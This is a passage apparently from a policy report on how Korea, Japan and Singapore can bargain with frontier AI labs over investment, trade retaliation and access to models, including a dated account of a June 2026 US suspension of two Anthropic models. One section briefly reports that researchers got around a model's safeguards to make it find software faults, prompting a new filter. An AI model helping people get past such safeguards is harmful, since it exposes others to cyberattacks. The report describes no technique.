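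Voluntary agreements can still be useful. British government scientists have tested frontier models before release because labs agreed to let them, and signing a memorandum shows a lab's staff that their managers approve of the cooperation. Anthropic's memorandum with Japan could give the Japanese government the same kind of access. But it probably gives Japan little leverage in Dahl's sense, since Anthropic already shared models with British and American testers and presumably finds the results valuable.

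The American states' agreement with OpenAI was also set out in memoranda but went much further. OpenAI could not safely restructure while the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, might go to court to stop it, and SoftBank's deadline made delay expensive. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had opposed the original plan, describes the terms in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). Directors must put the company's mission ahead of shareholders' interests in decisions on safety and security, and the Foundation can halt the release of a model. The campaign still considers the restructuring contrary to OpenAI's charitable purpose but calls these terms a substantial improvement.

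The attorneys general succeeded because OpenAI needed something only they could give, and needed it by a certain date. A deployer state seldom has that kind of leverage. It has the most leverage just before it signs a large contract or approves a connection to public systems, so it should ask for incident reports or test results then, and write those requirements into the contract. If it signs a memorandum before the purchase, it gives the lab some of the publicity the lab wants before obtaining anything binding.

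Chatham House recommends that states negotiate guaranteed long-term access to advanced models and specify when either side may suspend the arrangement. If a lab promised not to withdraw for commercial reasons and then did, a court could award damages. But an American government order like the one that made Anthropic suspend two models in June 2026 would override the contract, and most suppliers' terms excuse them when the law prevents delivery. Singapore's disconnected servers offer more practical protection, because a model already installed on them may keep working after the lab stops supplying new ones, at least until the licence or the hardware needs renewal.

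## Staying attractive to investment

A lab that sells its models in a country may also open offices, hire engineers and rent data centres there. Governments want this investment, and the fear of losing it can lead them to abandon a rule long before they would have to enforce it.

The argument for regulating lightly to attract investment has four premises: labs can invest in another country instead, they consider regulation when choosing where to invest, the investment is worth more to the state than the rule, and other states will undercut any state that is strict. If all four hold, the result is a race to the bottom, in which every government ends up with weaker rules than it wanted.

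Governments can instead compete by offering different combinations of rules and benefits. *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (Tiebout, 1956) argued that towns would offer different mixes of taxes and services and that people would move to the mix they preferred, with some choosing high taxes and good schools. A lab may likewise accept a demanding rule in a place that has enough electricity.

### What the labs have promised

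| Date | Country | Project | Size | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Korea | OpenAI data centres with SK and Samsung | No sum given | Agreements to explore; behind schedule |
| May 2026 | Singapore | OpenAI applied AI lab and training | Over S$300 million, 200 roles | Memorandum, no timetable for the money |
| July 2026 | Korea | Anthropic data centre with SK Telecom | About 1 gigawatt | Preliminary agreement |
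| October 2026 | Japan | Anthropic data centre with NTT DATA | Up to 1 trillion yen, 500 megawatts | In talks |
| November 2026 | Korea | Anthropic as main tenant of a GS Group campus | Part of 2.4 gigawatts | Non-binding letter of intent |

In October 2025, OpenAI announced its Korean agreements, including a memorandum with the science ministry on sites outside Seoul (OpenAI, 2025). *SK, 엔비디아·MS 등과 AI 동맹 확대…7500억달러 인프라 협력* (박, 2026) reports Anthropic's agreement with SK Telecom. The most recent project is in the city of Donghae. *Anthropic in Talks to Anchor Asia's Largest AI Data Center* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Korean newspaper's report that Anthropic has an exclusive period to negotiate a lease there and may also buy a stake.

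MDDI's *Singapore signs first Memorandum of Understanding with OpenAI* (2026) describes OpenAI's first applied AI lab outside the United States. Cheng's *OpenAI to open Singapore AI lab as Apac investments ramp up* (2026) converts the sum to $234 million. The Osaka figures come from AiSeek's *NTT Plans Up to 1 Trillion Yen Osaka Hub* (2026), which summarises a Nikkei report. A construction contract is expected by March 2027 and a partial opening in 2028.

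The much larger figures in circulation mostly measure Korean sales to American firms, not American investment in Korea. During President Lee Jae Myung's visit to San Francisco in July 2026, Korean and foreign companies agreed to pursue projects worth $950 billion. Of this, $750 billion is chips that SK Group will supply, according to The Korea Times' *Korean, global tech firms agree on $950 bil. cooperation projects* (2026). Another $200 billion comes from a memorandum under which Samsung would make chips for the American designer Broadcom, according to *Samsung, SK, Hyundai expand AI partnerships with Big Tech firms* (Nam, 2026).

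### Whether labs can go elsewhere

Developers can move offices easily. *OpenAI steps up Singapore footprint, in talks to lease 100,000 sq ft* (Rashiwala and Young, 2026) reports that Anthropic rents about 100 desks in a serviced office in Singapore, while OpenAI was negotiating for five floors of a tower. But a sales office has to be near its customers, so a team that sells to Samsung belongs in Seoul whatever the AI law requires. A regional team in Singapore could serve Indonesian and Thai customers from Kuala Lumpur or Sydney instead, which makes Singapore the most exposed of the three countries to losing offices.

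Data centres depend much more on power and land. In Osaka, the project's planners expect to start with other power sources, such as fuel cells, because connecting to the grid will take so long. Chatham House thinks energy may become the main limit on AI by 2030 and may give middle powers their greatest leverage. The Gulf states have cheap fuel, and Canada, Sweden and Finland have cool climates that reduce the energy a data centre needs.

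Labs have other sites, but while computing power is short, giving up a good site means losing capacity they need. OpenAI buys capacity in Malaysia from the Australian company Firmus, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia-backed AI firm Firmus signs deal with OpenAI for Malaysia data centre* (2026). Anthropic has reportedly agreed to rent capacity in West Virginia for $45 billion over six years, according to Hsiao's *Anthropic reportedly commits US$45 billion to Nscale for AI computing capacity* (2026). A lab that is short of computing power wants a site in Osaka as well as one in West Virginia. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Compute Country Lead, Japan for Multi-Gigawatt Remit* (2026) reports that Anthropic is hiring someone in Tokyo to bring several gigawatts online.

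### How much a rule about models matters

Most of the duties that deployer states impose on models apply to a lab wherever it puts its data centres. If Anthropic rented servers in Malaysia instead of Donghae, it would still have to give the Korean ministry the same risk assessment, because the AI Basic Act also covers companies that serve Koreans from abroad. The rule therefore makes selling in Korea slightly more expensive without making the country a less attractive site for data centres.

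Taxes, electricity prices, planning law and, to some extent, copyright law do depend on where a company does its work. Japan's permissive rules on training data could attract a training centre, and tightening them could drive one away. A government worried about investment should therefore examine these factors more closely than incident-reporting requirements.

Research on older industries suggests that modest compliance costs rarely decide where firms go. *Environmental Regulation and the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing* (Jaffe, Peterson and colleagues, 1995) reviewed the evidence on pollution rules and found little sign of a large effect on competitiveness, partly because compliance was a small share of most firms' costs. The $5 million compliance cost in the earlier example is less than 0.1% of what Anthropic would pay each year in West Virginia.

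Stricter rules can still reduce other kinds of investment. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) found that funding for young European technology companies fell relative to funding for American ones after the GDPR took effect. A privacy lawyer takes up a far larger share of a ten-person start-up's budget than of OpenAI's. The finding is therefore a good reason to exempt small firms, but it is weak evidence that stricter rules would lead a frontier lab to cancel a data centre.

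A lab could also withhold investment as a punishment. This threat has the same weakness as a state's threat to close its market, because the lab would lose a site it wants by carrying it out. But the lab can hide its real reason by choosing another country and blaming the price of electricity. Ministers who cannot tell whether a lab is bluffing or refusing to invest may make concessions even when no lab has threatened them.

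### After the building is up

In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon described how bargaining power shifts to the host government once a foreign company has invested. Before a mine opens, nobody knows whether it will be profitable, and the company has the money and expertise. The government therefore offers low taxes and a long concession. Once the mine is profitable, the company cannot move the shafts and railways, so the government can raise taxes or demand a share. Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain, because the original terms go out of date.

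Unlike a mine, a data centre is only partly fixed in place. The building and its grid connection cannot move, but the chips can, and they lose much of their value within a few years even if they stay. AiSeek reports that servers could raise the cost of the Osaka project from 1 trillion yen to several trillion. If the total were 3 trillion yen, only a third would be fixed in place.

The fixed part also belongs to someone else. NTT DATA would build the Osaka centre and GS Group is building the Donghae campus, with Anthropic as a tenant. Once GS has spent the money, it needs Anthropic to stay, and it will probably lobby the Korean government for whatever keeps its tenant happy. In that case construction weakens the state's position. Much depends on the lease, because a lab that has to pay for six years whether or not it uses the building has sunk costs of its own. A government could make a long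 minimum lease a condition of a fast grid connection. Anthropic would also have sunk costs if it owned a stake in the Donghae campus.

Hosting extends a state's legal reach, because Korea could stop a training run in Donghae. But a lab that foresaw this could train its models in the United States and use the Korean servers only to answer customers' requests. Data centres also grow in stages, so a government that hopes for the next stage has a reason to treat the tenant well during the current one. AI labs also renew their technology faster than almost any manufacturer. Stephen Kobrin (1987) found in *Testing the Bargaining Hypothesis in the Manufacturing Sector in Developing Countries* that the shift of power Vernon described was not inevitable in manufacturing, because firms could keep their advantage by bringing in new technology.

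Sales offices barely fit Vernon's account at all. Anthropic could give up 100 rented desks without losing anything comparable to a mine.

### Before and after Korea's law

Announced commitments in Korea have risen since the AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. OpenAI had already agreed to explore data centres before then, and Anthropic has since opened a Seoul office and signed preliminary agreements for two very large sites. OpenAI's project has slowed, but the head of its Korean company gave a technical reason. He says in 안 (2026), in *삼성·SK와 짓는 '스타게이트 코리아'…오픈AI "예상보다 시간 걸려" [일문일답]* that the data centres OpenAI needs now differ from those it had in mind in October 2025.

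This comparison cannot prove that the law attracted investment, or even that it did no harm, because too much else changed in the same months. *Altman bets on Samsung, SK as AI race intensifies* (Jie, 2026) reports that SK Hynix's customers were asking for more than twice as many memory chips as it could supply. This shortage gave labs a strong reason to build ties with Korean groups. *South Korea AI investment* (Dina, 2026) describes an $880 billion Korean plan that includes 18.4 gigawatts of data centres. Anthropic's revenue and need for computing power were also growing very fast worldwide, and its plans in Japan, where the AI law has no fines, expanded over the same period.

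It is hard to say when the Act began to affect investment, because Korea's parliament passed it in December 2024, so OpenAI already knew its main duties when it signed the 2025 agreements, and the science ministry's grace period on fines has not ended. Nobody can count the projects that labs considered for Korea and quietly put elsewhere. The record is still evidence against the claim that passing such a law immediately scares labs away, but it is unknown whether enforcing the law would.

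### What ministers and companies say

Governments often describe investment as a central aim, though they seldom say outright that they keep rules light to please labs. When OpenAI signed its Singapore agreement, the digital ministry's top official, Chng Kai Fong, named "anchoring global frontier companies here" as part of the country's strategy. Japan's government has said it wants Japan to be the world's most AI-friendly country. Yi (2026) reports in *$950 bil. chip partnerships reinforce Korea's place in global AI supply chain* that President Lee presented Korea as a global test bed for AI.

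Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, has praised Korea for using the law's first year for guidance instead of enforcement. Frederico Costa, its head of AI policy for Asia and the Pacific, said this was the right order because it gave companies and officials time to make the duties workable. 김 (2026) reports in *같은 AI도 나라 바뀌면 다시 만들어야"…AWS가 짚은 규제 장벽* that Costa often recommends Korea's example to other governments writing AI rules.

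AWS has a financial interest, since it would save money if other countries copied Korea's lenient first year. It sells access to other companies' models, is working with SK on a data centre in Ulsan, and wants more Korean public contracts. 김 (2026), in *[현장] AWS "공공기관도 AI 선택권 있어야"…정부 "혁신에 무게*, reports that an AWS executive argued in July that public bodies should be free to choose their AI services.

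Costa also cited a survey by the consultancy Strand Partners, which has produced such research for AWS. European companies said they spent about 40% of their technology budgets on compliance, and those unsure of their legal duties planned about 20% less AI investment than the others. The 40% figure covers all compliance, not just AI rules, and the 20% figure is a correlation with uncertainty about the law, not with how strict it is. Costa said that the largest costs come from having to rebuild the same service for each market, and seldom from one country's rules, so his point is not an objection to a Korean duty that matches California's.

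Korea's caution may be due more to a trade commitment than to fear of losing investment. According to the Korea Economic Institute's *What the Updated U.S.-Korea Trade Terms Signal for Investors and Policymakers*, Korea and the United States agreed in November 2025 that American companies should face no discrimination or unnecessary barriers in digital services.

### What the investment is worth

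Announced investment figures overstate what a country gains. OpenAI's S$300 million commitment is about 0.04% of Singapore's yearly output, even if the company spends it all in one year, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits $300m to boost AI skills, offer tools and solutions* notes that the company gave no timeframe. Part of the money will pay engineers who would have found good jobs elsewhere. Suppose a fifth of it, S$60 million, is a real gain, and a new reporting duty makes OpenAI five percentage points more likely to cancel. The duty then costs Singapore S$3 million in expected gains, and a single useful warning about a dangerous model could easily be worth more than that.

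More money is at stake with data centres. At the prices given earlier for a cluster of 100,000 chips, a one-gigawatt data centre costs roughly $25 billion. If a tenth of that is a gain to Korea, the same five-point fall in the chance of investment means an expected loss of $125 million. A ministry might reasonably hesitate to risk that much for copies of incident reports. But a rule about models is least likely to affect this kind of investment, so five points is probably far too high. If the true figure is a tenth of a point, the expected loss is $2.5 million.

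### Whether other states undercut

Several governments are moving towards stricter rules. Although it competes with Singapore for regional offices, Australia announced in November 2026 that it would require frontier developers that want to do business there to undergo independent evaluation and report incidents. It would also create a regulator to supervise them. ZDNet Korea reports that the plan followed an AI agent's intrusion into a government website, and that officials felt OpenAI had told them too little about it. Australia has not yet set the thresholds or timetable, so labs still have time to press for lighter terms.

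The pattern Schwab and colleagues found is harder to interpret. Brazil and Chile, like Kenya and Nigeria with their demanding bills, are legislating ahead of several G7 members, most of which have more AI industry. This contradicts the idea that every deployer state competes by offering light rules. It fits a narrower version quite well, in which states with little investment from labs can be strict because they have little to lose. Korea does not fit, since it has a great deal of AI industry and a binding law. Kenya fits only partly, because Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced a $1 billion data-centre project there in 2024. States also risk little by drafting a bill. If Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria weaken theirs before passing them, the fear of losing investment will look more important than it does now.

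### Rules that attract companies

Clear rules can themselves attract companies. Most of the largest American companies are incorporated in Delaware, partly because its specialised court makes the outcome of disputes easier to predict. William Cary's *Federalism and Corporate Law* (1974) objected that Delaware wins this business by favouring managers over shareholders, and other critics have since agreed. Delaware's success is therefore good evidence that companies like predictable rules, but not that they like strict ones.

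Anthropic's Korean head, Choi Ki-young, listed South Korea's comprehensive AI law among the reasons for opening the Seoul office, alongside the country's chip industry and its ambition to be a top-three AI power, according to 이. Companies naturally praise a country they have just entered, but Choi also named safety as one of the things that set Anthropic apart from OpenAI. A lab that markets itself on safety already does much of what a safety rule requires, and it gains if its rivals have to do the same.

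Trusted testing could help in a similar way. OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, mentioned Singapore's "trusted institutions" when the company announced its lab there. If cautious banks across Asia accepted a Singaporean test result, a developer could show them all the same report instead of answering each bank's questions separately. The benefit depends on other countries recognising the test, which Singapore cannot arrange alone.

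Korea could make itself more attractive to investors by setting an end date for its grace period. AWS praises the grace period, but the survey it cites links uncertainty about legal duties to lower investment.

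## Trade retaliation and loss of access to models

Korea made its November 2025 promise on digital services to the American government. Any ministry that makes demands of OpenAI or Anthropic has to deal with that government as well as the company. The company can comply, refuse or leave the market. The American government can put tariffs on the country's exports, order the company to stop serving people there, or make the same demand of the company itself.

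### How the home state changes the sums

Tariffs can cost a deployer state far more than the AI market is worth. *South Korea's Antitrust Regime Burdens American Innovators* (Nicastro, Balbontin and Kim, 2026) reports that Korea sold the United States more than $125 billion in goods in 2025. A tariff increase of five percentage points would add about $6.25 billion a year in duties. American buyers would pay much of that, but if Korean exporters absorbed a fifth, they would lose $1.25 billion. A 1% chance of such a tariff therefore has an expected cost of $12.5 million. That is a lot to risk for a local office and some documents, which cost the lab only $5 million in the earlier example.

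The lab knows that ministers make this calculation. If it complains in Washington and then believes the chance of enforcement has fallen from 20% to 5%, it will refuse the $15 million demand it would otherwise have met. Complaining takes only some lobbying. The American government can therefore weaken a foreign rule without imposing, or perhaps even mentioning, a tariff.

A lab and its government often disagree. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in the same year that American trade officials were defending the country's technology companies abroad. A state that uses a lab's models may want the same thing from the lab as the lab's government does, or may share the lab's interest in keeping a service running.

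Loss of access to models affects users rather than exporters, and it does the most harm if a US government order covers every American lab at once.

### How Section 301 works

The American government's main legal tool against foreign digital rules is Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. It lets the US Trade Representative (USTR), the official in charge of trade negotiations, act without first winning a case before an international tribunal. A typical case goes through five steps:

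1. USTR opens an investigation, either because a company has petitioned for one or on its own initiative, and asks the foreign government for talks.
2. USTR decides whether the practice meets the legal test, normally within a year. Under Section 301(b), the practice must be unreasonable or discriminatory and must burden or restrict American commerce.
3. USTR proposes a response and invites public comments.
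4. USTR imposes tariffs or restrictions on services, or accepts an agreement in which the other government changes the practice.
5. The measures lapse after four years unless an American industry asks USTR to continue them.

A practice can be "unreasonable" under the second step without breaking any treaty, so a country cannot protect itself simply by obeying trade law. USTR can also choose goods unrelated to the dispute under the fourth step, for example by imposing a tariff on cars in response to a rule on AI models.

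Two cases from 2026, neither about digital rules, illustrate the steps. Xinhua's *U.S. launches Section 301 investigation against Germany* reports that, after months of talks failed, USTR opened an investigation on 18 June into whether Germany pays too little for new medicines. In November, USTR (2026) completed the second step against 14 economies, finding that their excess manufacturing capacity was unreasonable and burdened American commerce, and proposed tariffs at the same time. Financial News' *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods* (2026) lists proposed rates of 15% for the EU and up to 20% for China, with comments due by 5 January 2027.

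Section 301 became more important in February 2026, when the US Supreme Court struck down President Trump's "reciprocal" tariffs, which he had imposed under an emergency-powers law. According to The Korea Times' *USTR seeks ‘outcomes’ on digital regulation with S. Korea, Australia, EU*, the administration launched Section 301 investigations to rebuild its tariff programme. Each new tariff now needs a finding against a particular foreign practice, and a digital rule that mostly affects American companies is an obvious candidate.

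### What Korea promised

*The United States and Korea Agree to the Korea Strategic Trade*, USTR's fact sheet on the trade and investment deal, contains the wording of Korea's promise. The two countries commit to ensure that American companies "are not discriminated against and do not face unnecessary barriers" in laws and policies on digital services, including network usage fees and online platform regulations. Korea also agreed to ease the transfer of data abroad, including location data. In return, the United States promised to remove its reciprocal tariffs on certain Korean exports, a type of tariff that the Supreme Court struck down three months later.

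The phrase "digital services" in the promise is broad enough to cover a chatbot, although the promise does not mention AI. Korea could meet the first half of the promise by treating American and Korean labs alike, but Washington could still object under the second half that a duty on both was unnecessary.

Korea's AI Basic Act is open to both complaints. The duty to name a domestic representative applies only to foreign companies, though Korean companies already have an address where the ministry can reach them. The safety duty applies to any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, but no Korean model has reached that figure, so in practice the duty covers only foreign labs. Korea's best defence is that California uses the same threshold. A lower threshold would make the law look more even-handed but would create more paperwork for Korean developers.

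Japan accepted a more specific limit in its 2019 digital trade agreement with the United States, which forbids either country from demanding a program's source code, or the algorithms in it, as a condition of sale. Regulators may still ask for them in a particular investigation. Japan could probably require a lab to let officials test a model through the ordinary interface, since that reveals no code. It is less clear whether the ban covers a model's trained parameters, because nobody writes them as source code.

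### The American list of barriers

The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) publishes an annual list of foreign trade barriers, the National Trade Estimate. In the 2026 edition, sent to Congress on 31 March, USTR (2026) argues that Korea deliberately excluded American companies from purchases of AI infrastructure. Its example is a May 2025 tender in which Korea's science ministry restricted who could bid to supply high-performance AI chips. Asia Business Daily's *Three More Pages on Korea's Digital Barriers* (2026) says the section on these purchases is new and that the Korean chapter grew by three pages from 2025, to ten.

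The complaint concerns companies that sell computing infrastructure and does not address duties on model developers. But if a government asks every bidder for test results in a programme that also excludes foreign bidders, American officials may object to both conditions.

The other digital complaints are older and include Korea's plans to regulate online platforms, its debate over network fees and its limits on exporting map data. According to Asia Business Daily, USTR wrote that some rules that formally apply to everyone may affect global platforms more. Korea's trade ministry replied the next day that it would keep consulting the United States on these issues (Lee, 2026, *South Korea signals continued engagement after US flags data, platform concerns*).

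Korea had already given way on maps. On 3 March 2026 it conditionally approved Google's request to export detailed map data, 19 years after Google first asked. The official reason was tourism, but analysts cited by Asia Business Daily saw the approval mainly as a bargaining chip in the tariff talks.

### Threats against Europe, and tariffs that took effect

The EU has faced the most open threats. On 21 July 2026, 25 members of Congress urged Trump to open trade investigations into European technology rules (Foo's *US lawmakers urge Trump to act against EU tech rules* (2026)). Three days later Trump said he would, complaining of billions of dollars in fines on American companies (CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* (2026)). The EU had just fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act. Trump was also considering a tariff, according to Ingham's *Trump orders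 301 investigation into EU over Google's €890m fine* (2026). The US Trade Representative does not appear to have formally opened the investigation.

Trump has also threatened a 100% tariff on goods from EU countries that plan new taxes on digital services, according to Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*.

It is easy to confuse these threats with the tariffs that European exporters actually face. The table separates them.

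| Measure | Reason given | About digital rules? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% on $1.3 billion of French goods (2020) | France's digital tax | Yes | Suspended in 2021 before taking effect |
| "Reciprocal" tariffs (2025) | Trade deficits | Mostly not | Collected, then struck down |
| 100% on certain EU countries | New digital taxes | Yes | Threat |
| Investigation of the EU (July 2026) | Fines on technology companies | Yes | Announced, no tariff |
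| 15% on EU goods (November 2026) | Excess manufacturing capacity | No | Proposed |

In November 2026 USTR was seeking comments on changes to its Section 301 action against Brazil. The action grew out of a 2025 investigation that covered ethanol, corruption and deforestation as well as digital trade and electronic payments, so it is impossible to say how much of it is a response to Brazil's digital rules.

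Threats have nevertheless changed some policies. In June 2025 Canada dropped its digital services tax two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, told Congress in 2026 that France had held off on raising its digital tax to 6%, and gave this as an example of the "outcomes" he wants from Korea, Australia and the EU. He said some Section 301 actions were already in draft. ITIF's *South Korea's Single-Firm Conduct Regulation* (2025) says Korea paused one platform bill after American objections but then advanced another.

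It is much harder to find an AI rule that a government dropped because of a tariff threat. The closest candidate is the EU's delay of its rules for high-risk systems. American officials had pressed for lighter digital regulation, but the European Commission blamed late technical standards, and large European companies had also asked for a delay. Korea's grace period on AI fines pleases American companies too, but Korean start-ups also wanted it. Both governments had enough domestic reasons to act without American pressure.

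Taxes and platform rules may be more tempting targets for retaliation than AI laws. A digital tax takes money from American companies every year, and a fine under the Digital Markets Act can run to hundreds of millions of euros. Korea's maximum AI fine is trivial by comparison. The EU is more exposed to retaliation because its fines on frontier labs rise with their worldwide turnover. Washington's response to the first large EU fine on an American AI developer will be better evidence of what it tolerates than its lack of response so far.

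### Do Korean fines discriminate?

The American case against Korea relies partly on figures from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that has long argued against strict regulation of technology companies. Its funders have included Google, Amazon and other large technology firms. The figures may still be right, but ITIF's interest in the result is a reason to check them.

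In their ITIF study, Nicastro and colleagues compiled the fines that the Korea Fair Trade Commission imposed from 2016 to 2025. The average fine on an American company was 21 times the average on a Korean one. They conclude that the data suggest a bias against leading American technology firms.

The usual reply is that large companies receive large fines. The Commission calculates most fines from the sales connected with the violation, so a global chip designer will pay far more than a local building contractor that rigged a bid. A few very large fines can also raise the average well above what most companies pay. In December 2016 the Commission fined the American company Qualcomm about 1.03 trillion won over its patent licences, and Korea's Supreme Court upheld the fine in 2023. If nineteen other companies had each paid 10 billion won, the average for all twenty would be 61 billion won,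 about six times what each of the nineteen paid.

The study's breakdown supports much of this reply. Abuse of a dominant market position accounts for 87% of the fines on American companies, and excluding those cases lowers the ratio from 21:1 to 3:1. Only a dominant company can commit this offence, and the dominant companies in search, app stores and mobile chips are often American.

Size does not explain everything, however. Nicastro and colleagues also compared fines with sales, and found that foreign companies' share of the fines was eight percentage points above their share of corporate sales in Korea, while the share paid by large Korean conglomerates, such as Samsung and Hyundai, was eight points below theirs. The Commission should explain these gaps, though they are much smaller than a factor of 21, and a company's share of sales does not show how often it breaks the law. A better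 test would compare fines for similar violations as a percentage of the affected sales.

ITIF's *Korea's Proposed Fairness Act* (2026) acknowledges that Korea has also enforced its competition law vigorously against Korean companies. Wolters Kluwer's *Main Developments in Competition Law and Policy 2025* calls the enforcement "at times arguably over-assertive", which criticizes its strictness rather than any bias by nationality. Other Korean regulators also punish Korean firms heavily. In August 2025, the privacy commission fined SK Telecom about 135 billion won for a data leak, more than it had fined Google and Meta combined in 2022.

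The evidence for discrimination is therefore mixed, but USTR decides for itself whether a practice is discriminatory. A regulator can prepare for this by publishing how it calculated each fine and by bringing its first AI case against a Korean company, if one has broken the same rule as a foreign developer.

### June 2026, day by day

The most serious interruption of access so far was unrelated to foreign regulation. It began with Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software faults. In April 2026, Anthropic considered it too dangerous for general release and offered it only to vetted organisations, through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their systems first.

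Foreign governments had to ask Washington as well as Anthropic. Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said on 2 June that her ministry and the US Treasury had agreed on access for the Japanese government and some banks. In the Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki* (2026), she says that the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had promised access in about two weeks and that it took three, and she thanks him for keeping his commitment. She also noted that Anthropic is a private company, "even if the government is taking a leading role".

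On the same day, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in 15 countries to the programme. Herald Business lists Samsung, SK Hynix, SK Telecom and the state's internet security agency among the Korean ones. SK Telecom soon lost its access, even though it had been a shareholder in Anthropic since 2023. Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*, citing Wired, reports that the White House asked Anthropic to revoke the access over the company's alleged ties to China, and that Anthropic did so immediately.

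On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of Glasswing partners.

The American order came three days later, on Friday 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality right away, so it switched both models off for all customers. Its older models stayed available.

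The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around some of Fable 5's safeguards and make it identify software faults. Anthropic objected that the faults were minor and that weaker models could find them too. It accepted that a government should be able to block an unsafe model, but wanted a transparent procedure set out in law.

The order's legal basis was new. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department treated the use of a model over the internet as an export. In three earlier opinions, the department had said that remote use of software was not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to give it power over remote use. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

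On 26 June the department let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to certain "trusted partners" (CNA, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'*, 2026). *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that these were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after eighteen days, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Foreign members of Project Glasswing still had to wait for Mythos 5.

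At about the same time, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners. *US tightens AI export controls, extending restrictions to OpenAI's GPT-5.6* (Ko, 2026) calls this an export control, but *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Mayer Brown and Sobhan, 2026) describes a government request that OpenAI followed. The difference hardly mattered to Korea's science ministry, which had joined OpenAI's programme for trusted governments on 26 May and still could not get the model. A court that struck down the June order would not necessarily stop such requests.

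### What the American government got

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) sets out the terms on which Fable 5 returned. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also interrupts harmless programming work more often, and it was applied to all users, including those in Seoul and Singapore.

Anthropic made four promises to the government as well:

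- designated agencies can test important new models, and their safeguards, before a broad release;
- the company will quickly tell the government about serious ways around its safeguards;
- its staff and computing power will support joint research;
- it will work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic was already doing some of this, having worked with American testers for nearly two years, so by Dahl's measure the government added less influence than the list suggests. But the new filter changed a frontier model's safeguards in every country, and the government obtained it within three weeks. No deployer state has achieved anything comparable. The company could not sell the model at all until officials were satisfied, so the government did not have to threaten a fine.

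The episode also shows that a deployer state might gain from a home state's safety demands. If the filter makes attacks harder, Korean hospitals benefit without Korea using any leverage. But American officials chose what to test and when to stop. They had no duty to ask whether the filter worked in Korean or to share the results with the Korean government.

### Responses in Seoul, Tokyo and Singapore

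The order caught Korea's government unprepared. Two days later, an official said the science ministry was verifying the facts and discussing a response with the Office of National Security (Nam, 2026, *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty*). As of 29 June, the ministry was still talking to both labs and had no clear result. Lim Jong-in, a security scholar at Korea University, urged the government to use the country's strength in chips to become a trusted partner. Others called for stronger domestic models, which Korea was already funding.

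Anthropic opened its Seoul office during the suspension. Its executives told Korean reporters that they expected access to resume within days and declined to discuss the telecom company's case, according to Edaily.

Katayama took the news more calmly. On 16 June she said a pause was not necessarily a major problem, because Japan was still setting up its tests. She was worried that the three days of open release might already have increased the risk of attacks, and that the US government had not yet explained the matter officially. According to the Financial Services Agency's transcript, she said it would be enough for the United States to treat Japan "on a most-favored basis" when deciding what to disclose. She also pointed out that another company, apparently OpenAI, was still testing its model with Japan, and she wanted to speed up that work.

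A draft update of Japan's national AI plan, published on 19 June, named Claude Mythos as a reason for the update, according to the website Tech Jack Solutions. Daiwa Institute of Research (2026) advised the government to take part early in writing the American safety standards, to buy from more suppliers and to secure some domestic capacity. It also advised companies to plan for the loss of a model as they would for any other emergency.

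In Singapore the debate was about dependence on foreign models. The Straits Times commentary *Is Singapore ready for an AI outage?* (2026) described a hypothetical case in which a bank's AI assistant stops in the middle of an identity check. Opposition MP Kenneth Tiong asked how the government would secure access to frontier models and what lag behind the frontier would be acceptable. The digital ministry, MDDI (2026), answered on 7 July that frontier models matter for advanced research and cybersecurity, but that these uses are a small part of demand. It expected export controls to continue and planned to keep several providers.

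The ministry did not answer Tiong's question about an acceptable lag. Its reasoning is sound for most offices, since Anthropic's older models worked throughout the suspension. It is weakest for cybersecurity, where a defender using models a few months old may face attackers with newer ones.

### Dependence and its costs to both sides

Controlling access to models lets the American government put pressure on other states with less harm to its own economy than tariffs cause. A tariff on Korean goods raises prices for American buyers, whereas keeping a few Korean organisations off a list of trusted partners does the United States almost no harm, so the threat is credible. The government can also renew the threat easily, because each new model needs a new list. A finance ministry that has just thanked Washington for access to one model, and hopes for access to the next, has a reason to discourage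 other ministries from confronting an American lab.

There is no public evidence that the American government has used access in this way. The June order applied to all foreigners, whatever their countries' AI rules, and its stated purpose was security. The published details of the two finance ministries' agreement on Mythos do not mention Japanese regulation. But such a condition would leave little evidence, and ministers may be cautious even if nobody has threatened them.

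A wider cut-off costs the American side far more. Anthropic's sales averaged about $120 million a day in the first nine months of 2026. If a third came from abroad, as in 2025, eighteen days of foreign sales were worth about $730 million. Anthropic lost only part of that because its older models stayed on sale, but an order covering all its models would have put the whole sum at risk. Bove adds that the risk of another shutdown could have hurt the company's plans to go public.

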